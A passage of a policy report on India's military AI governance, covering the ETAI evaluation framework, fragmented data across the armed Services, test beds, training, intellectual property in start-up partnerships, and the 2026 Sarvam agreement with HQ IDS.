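The most concrete safeguard came instead from the Chief of Defence Staff, General Anil Chauhan, and the head of DRDO, Samir V. Kamat, who launched a framework called Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) on 17 October 2024. Gowri lists its five principles as reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Developers and evaluators can use it to judge a system throughout its development.

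For the fictional helicopter software, a reliability test might check whether it works as well in Himalayan cold as in desert heat. A transparency test might check whether a mechanic can see why the software flagged a part. Fairness matters little when software is checking a gearbox, but it matters a great deal in face recognition, which the ministry already uses in surveillance.

Gowri thinks principles are not enough. She argues that India's governance of defence AI "lacks explicit, enforceable regulatory mechanisms" and depends on each organisation's internal practices. No law sets penalties for ignoring the rules, so organisations have little reason to follow them. She wants clear rules, with humans closely involved at first and repeated checks after a system enters service.

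Her diagnosis is convincing, but statutory penalties may not be the best remedy. She suggests the European Union's AI Act as a possible model but acknowledges that it does not directly concern military AI, and the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The armed forces can also enforce rules through ministerial orders, because officers can be disciplined for disobeying them. No public order requires an AI system to pass an ETAI evaluation by someone other than its developer before it enters service, and issuing one would be a simpler fix.

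The ministry has not publicly answered Gowri, but its evidence to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology supports much of her argument. It presented ETAI as part of its response to the risks of military AI, along with human oversight of critical operations and monitoring after deployment. But its list of what India still needed included adopting "ETAI Framework or other" to build trustworthy systems. That wording suggests that ETAI was not yet compulsory.

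Asked about lethal autonomous weapons, the ministry said they could reduce casualties and extend the battlefield, but warned that machine-learning methods are "not amenable for verified decision making" and are likely to have unintended results. It thought a semi-automatic system, in which AI makes recommendations, could be very effective. The council has good reason to take its review duty seriously, because nobody can prove in advance that an autonomous weapon will always behave as intended.

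India has since presented the framework abroad as evidence of responsible conduct. On 21 October 2026 Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of the Lok Sabha, told the United Nations General Assembly's disarmament committee that India "has developed a domestic framework for evaluating the trustworthiness of AI in defence". She was almost certainly describing ETAI, because IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026) lists reliability, safety and transparency among the framework's principles. She added that India had co-sponsored the first informal UN exchanges on military AI, held in Geneva in June. IANS's report of her statement mentions no commitment to make the framework binding or to publish evaluation results.

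## Data, training and work with companies, start-ups and universities

The other four recommendations in the 2022 reply cover data, computers and test sites, trained people, and outside partners. In its 2019 order, the ministry adopted all the known advice on training and told DAIPA, the project agency, to write policies for working with industry. The order has no separate provision for a data management office or test beds, although DAIPA could have paid for both from its budget.

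### Data

The 2022 reply does not describe what the recommended data management framework, office and officer would do. In most organisations, such a framework sets rules for what people record, in what format, and who may see it, and the office and officer make sure people follow those rules.

Most military AI learns patterns from past examples, so it depends on good records. Hooda writes that someone has to gather the data from many sources, then clean, convert and combine it. The data also has to match the terrain where the AI will be used. For example, the Indian Army has to operate in both deserts and high-altitude areas, and desert records don't help build an algorithm for high altitudes.

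When each Service keeps its records separately, a model has fewer examples to learn from, which matters most for rare events. It also can't learn patterns that appear only when the Services' records are combined. Suppose drones cross a stretch of border at night. An Air Force radar logs a faint, slow track that could be a bird, and a nearby Army post logs a burst of radio signals that could be from a farmer's handset. Together the records suggest a drone, but a model can learn the connection only from both sets, matched by time and place. If the Services record times and positions differently, someone has to reconcile thousands of entries first.

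This problem badly affects software that flags departures from normal behaviour, which is the method the task force discussed. Vikramaditya (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Modern Warfare*, explains that recognising a target in a single image is a fairly contained task. Noticing a change in an enemy's movements, communications or supplies, however, means combining many kinds of data over a long period.

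Apart from the council's guidance on data sharing, the order did little to bring the records together, and it did not require any Service to share its own. By March 2022 the Services had written a data policy and appointed data management officers, according to the 2022 reply in Indian Defence Industries. The reply does not mention a data management office. This may matter because an officer inside one Service can organise its records but presumably has no authority over the other two.

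Eleven months later Hooda wrote that military data was still "in service silos" and that machines could not read all of it. In February 2026, Joshi (2026) similarly argued in *AI in Modern Warfare* that models cannot cross-reference information without integrated data from all three Services. Part of Joshi's evidence, that the Air Force's and Navy's AI work was hardly visible at a public summit, is weak because an exhibition reveals little about how the Services store their data. In a paper dated April 2026, Vikramaditya wrote that India lacked the network architecture, data standards and institutions that would let its systems work together. That judgment carries more weight because it comes from a serving Navy captain.

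The Army has made progress internally. Joshi describes Trinetra, an AI application that gives Army commanders a single picture of operations and intelligence. The remaining problem seems to lie mainly between the Services. Joshi cites the technology adviser Subimal Bhattacharji, who blames slow adoption partly on rivalry among them.

Hooda wanted central repositories, which would make the data easy to use but carry the risk of theft and tampering that worried HQ IDS. It might be safer for each Service to store its own data in a common format and give the others access. The task force may have weighed these options, but the public summary of its advice is too short to show which it preferred.

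### Data centres and test beds

The task force also wanted larger data centres, which hold the records and processors used to train models, and a shared network of test beds. Joshi uses the number of graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing, as a rough measure of national computing power. India has about 38,000 and expects another 20,000 soon, while China has hundreds of thousands and the United States has millions. The armed forces' share of India's total is not public. Joshi cautions that the count measures capacity and speed rather than quality, since smaller models can often do as well as larger ones.

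Bigger data centres would solve only part of the problem. Hooda points out that the forces will have to process a lot of data at or near the user. For example, a drone cannot rely on a data centre in Delhi while its radio link is being jammed.

A test bed lets developers try a system under conditions close to those of real use. It matters most to suppliers that have no military equipment. For example, a start-up might write software to recognise tanks in drone video but have no tanks or firing range. It also isn't allowed to jam radio signals, so it has probably trained the software on pictures from the internet. A test bed could provide tanks under camouflage nets, desert heat, a jammer and Army footage that the company has never seen. The unseen footage is especially useful because developers can easily, and accidentally, tune software until it works well only on familiar pictures. The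 Army would also benefit because it could compare rival products on the same test.

Ajay Bhatt's 2022 reply describes progress on several recommendations but not on data centres or test beds. *From labs to battlefields* (2026), an opinion article in The Week, argued in August that testing facilities for defence start-ups had lagged behind policy. Business Standard's *India's armed forces turn to startups to build battlefield tech at speed* (2026) reported in November that Wing Commander Gaddam Sandeep, who commands an Air Force-linked innovation division in Bengaluru, had called for centralised testing facilities. The ministry had also told a parliamentary committee that India still needed national ranges for testing AI. Some test sites may well exist, but these statements suggest that the shared network the task force wanted is at best incomplete.

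### Training

On training, India's Ministry of Defence went further in the 2019 order than the courses that the task force is known to have recommended. The order aimed at a "critical mass" of data analysts, data scientists and AI specialists. It contained four measures:

- every defence training centre and academic institution would work out what its students needed and offer AI courses;
- the Services and other defence organisations would add AI modules to in-service training;
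- the Service headquarters would choose suitable people and sponsor them for diplomas, master's degrees and doctorates;
- defence personnel would take internships and sabbaticals at leading AI companies and universities.

The ministry ordered the first and third but only encouraged the other two. The idea for sponsored degrees and placements may have come from the task force's report or from the officials who drafted the order. DAIPA also had to review whether there were enough skilled users and developers.

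Some training followed within the year. The Indian Navy's *Tri-Services Workshop on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Big Data Analytics (BDA)* describes the first workshop on these subjects for all three Services, held over four days in November 2019 at INS Valsura, the Navy's main school for electrical training. By March 2022 the Services had nominated officers of various ranks for AI courses, in-house and at universities.

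The only known training total is from August 2022, when the Press Information Bureau reported that the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology had trained more than 1,000 professionals in AI and machine learning through certified courses. The ministry listed this among its steps "to train youth" and did not say how many of the trainees were in the armed forces, so the figure is a poor measure of military training, especially for forces with well over a million members. No figures for sponsored degrees or company placements are public.

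Hooda notes that officers change posts quickly and argues that AI specialists should stay in the field for long periods. Otherwise, an officer might spend two years on a master's degree and two more running an AI project, then move to a post unrelated to software. Hooda also wanted incentives and security clearances to bring in civilians. In 2026, The Week still described people who understand both AI and defence as scarce.

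### Industry and the ownership of trained models

The advice on partnerships assumed that government does not lead in AI. The ministry held this view before the task force reported. According to *Minister sets goals for Task Force*, the ministry stated in its May 2018 workshop text that most advances in AI research came from "the private sector and academia". In the 2018 press statement, carried by *Defence sector to use AI/ML*, it cited the private sector's lead as the reason for recommendations on start-ups and commercial industry.

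The premise was sound. By 2023, as Hooda observed, technology companies were spending billions of dollars on AI, and the armed forces could adapt many of the results, including image recognition, language processing and robotics.

The known version of the recommendation covers companies, start-ups and intellectual property but not universities. The full report probably covers universities too, because the terms of reference included selected academic institutions.

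The order left the terms to DAIPA, which had to write one policy on intellectual property and another on choosing and contracting with strategic industry partners. Neither policy has appeared publicly.

Ownership of a model is hard to settle when a company builds it and the military supplies training data. Suppose a company spends Rs 20 crore on a general image-recognition model, and the Army then supplies 10,000 hours of labelled drone footage to train it further. That training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so nobody can cleanly separate what the company paid for from what the Army's footage added.

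The company would like to sell the improved model to other customers and build its next product on it. The Army would like to keep it from foreign buyers, who could study it to find out which vehicles it misses, and may also want another company to repair or retrain it. If the Army owned everything, the best companies might stay away or charge much more, but if it owned nothing, it would depend on the company for every change.

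A contract could divide the rights, for example by letting the company keep the original model while the Army kept the footage and controlled the retrained version. Hooda called intellectual property in AI "a contentious matter" and wanted a balance between military and civilian interests, but did not propose terms. In the order, the ministry expected defence organisations to contribute and license patents, data and trade secrets, which suggests that it saw itself as an owner as well as a customer.

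In practice, the Services allow some commercial use. Commodore S. K. Singh, who runs the Navy's Technology Development Acceleration Cell, told the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2026 that the forces do not stop start-ups from selling dual-use products. His example, which Business Standard reported, was a firefighting robot developed with a Rs 1.5 crore grant. All three Services have ordered it, and so have oil and gas companies. Selling the robot reveals little about the Navy, but software trained on recordings of submarines would be much harder to share.

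### iDEX and DRDO's work with universities

Innovations for Defence Excellence (iDEX), the DDP's scheme for funding start-ups and other innovators, is one of the main ways small companies reach the armed forces. The 2022 reply says the Services were using it for AI projects but does not attribute the scheme to the task force.

iDEX reported in 2026 that it had received over 10,000 applications and worked with more than 600 start-ups and small firms. The ministry had cleared over 40 of their prototypes for procurement, or roughly one for every 15 companies. These figures cover all kinds of defence technology, and some of the companies may have joined too recently to have finished anything. Still, the ratio fits what the companies themselves complain about. In Deccan Chronicle's *Defence Startups Urged to Move Beyond Prototypes* (2026), Bala Praveen, the founder of Axial Aero and an iDEX winner,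 said that building the technology was easier than surviving the long wait for a military order.

According to the Press Information Bureau, DRDO supports AI research through joint centres of excellence with industry and academia, grants to outside researchers, and its Technology Development Fund. Its Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Bengaluru also helps start-ups and trains DRDO scientists. In the answer describing this work, the ministry credited the task force with the idea for the council, but not with DRDO's programmes.

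### The proposed AI centre and the Sarvam agreement

In April 2026 Sarvam, an AI company in Bengaluru, and other Indian start-ups were talking with the ministry about a Rs 300 crore centre of excellence for defence AI. Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026), citing The Economic Times, called the talks advanced. A day later, Kaur's *India Eyes ₹300 Crore Defence AI Hub as Startups Hold Talks* (2026) said progress was at an early stage. No announcement of the centre's opening has surfaced.

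The sum equals three years of DAIPA's original allocation. According to Business Today, the centre would train models on Indian data, including data on the country's terrain and climate. This would address Hooda's point about deserts and mountains. Kaur added that the centre would serve as a testing ground and might produce skilled staff. The plan overlaps with the task force's advice on data, test beds and training, though neither article connects the two.

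A firmer commitment came on 27 October, when Sarvam announced a memorandum of understanding with HQ IDS. Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026) gives its term as five years. Sarvam will design, build and deploy AI for operations, training and decision support, and provide technical help afterwards. The focus areas include finding targets and combining sensor data, with humans overseeing operational decisions, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026). Chanakya, a separate division of Sarvam, will do the work, using models such as Sarvam 105B on computers under Indian control.

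Most of these details come from the company, but HQ IDS has confirmed the partnership. Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) also lists research and knowledge management among the areas of cooperation.

The agreement could reduce duplication, because all three Services will get the same basic models and mapping systems. IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) reports that lessons from one Service's projects can help the next. But sharing a model does not by itself combine the Services' records. In the border example, Army and Air Force officers could use identical software and still miss the drone if each copy could access only one set of records. Sarvam and HQ IDS plan an "AI fabric" to connect parts of India's defences, which might help if the Services agree to share their records.

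The IANS and Business Standard reports do not cover the price, how HQ IDS chose Sarvam, or who will own models trained on military data. They also do not mention DAIPA, whose job was to write the policies on these subjects. Those terms would be especially important if all three Services depended on one company for their basic models, although a memorandum of this kind usually leaves such terms to later contracts.

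### Remaining gaps in November 2026

A month after the Sarvam announcement, officers and iDEX officials at the Bengaluru Tech Summit described gaps in manufacturing, AI and control over technology. They worried most about moving from a working prototype to large-scale production. Vipin Yadav, iDEX's deputy programme director, said that having a product ready "doesn't mean we will be able to deliver it in huge numbers". Singh, the Navy commodore, thought grants alone might not pay for production lines.

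The ministry has tried to make that step easier. iDEX offers minimum pilot orders, so a company is assured of some sales if its product passes validation. Business Standard reported that start-ups with iDEX or Technology Development Fund contracts worth up to Rs 250 crore in total can also get advances of up to 15% and payment for all their raw materials. They can also borrow against their intellectual property, so the ministry has a good reason to let them keep it.

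The Navy works with about 150 start-ups and has shown that working with them can succeed. It asked one company for an AI-powered camera that could see through murky water, and added sonar, an echo sounder and a metal detector as the project went on. The Navy now uses the combined system, and the company has adapted the technology for an underwater vehicle that steers itself.

Yadav also wanted developers to stop concentrating on larger models and build small ones for particular tasks, such as surveillance. This need not conflict with the Sarvam agreement, since engineers can use a large model in a data centre to help train a small one for a drone or a ship. But small models need data from the tasks they are built for, and much of that data is still in the separate stores that the task force's framework was supposed to organise.
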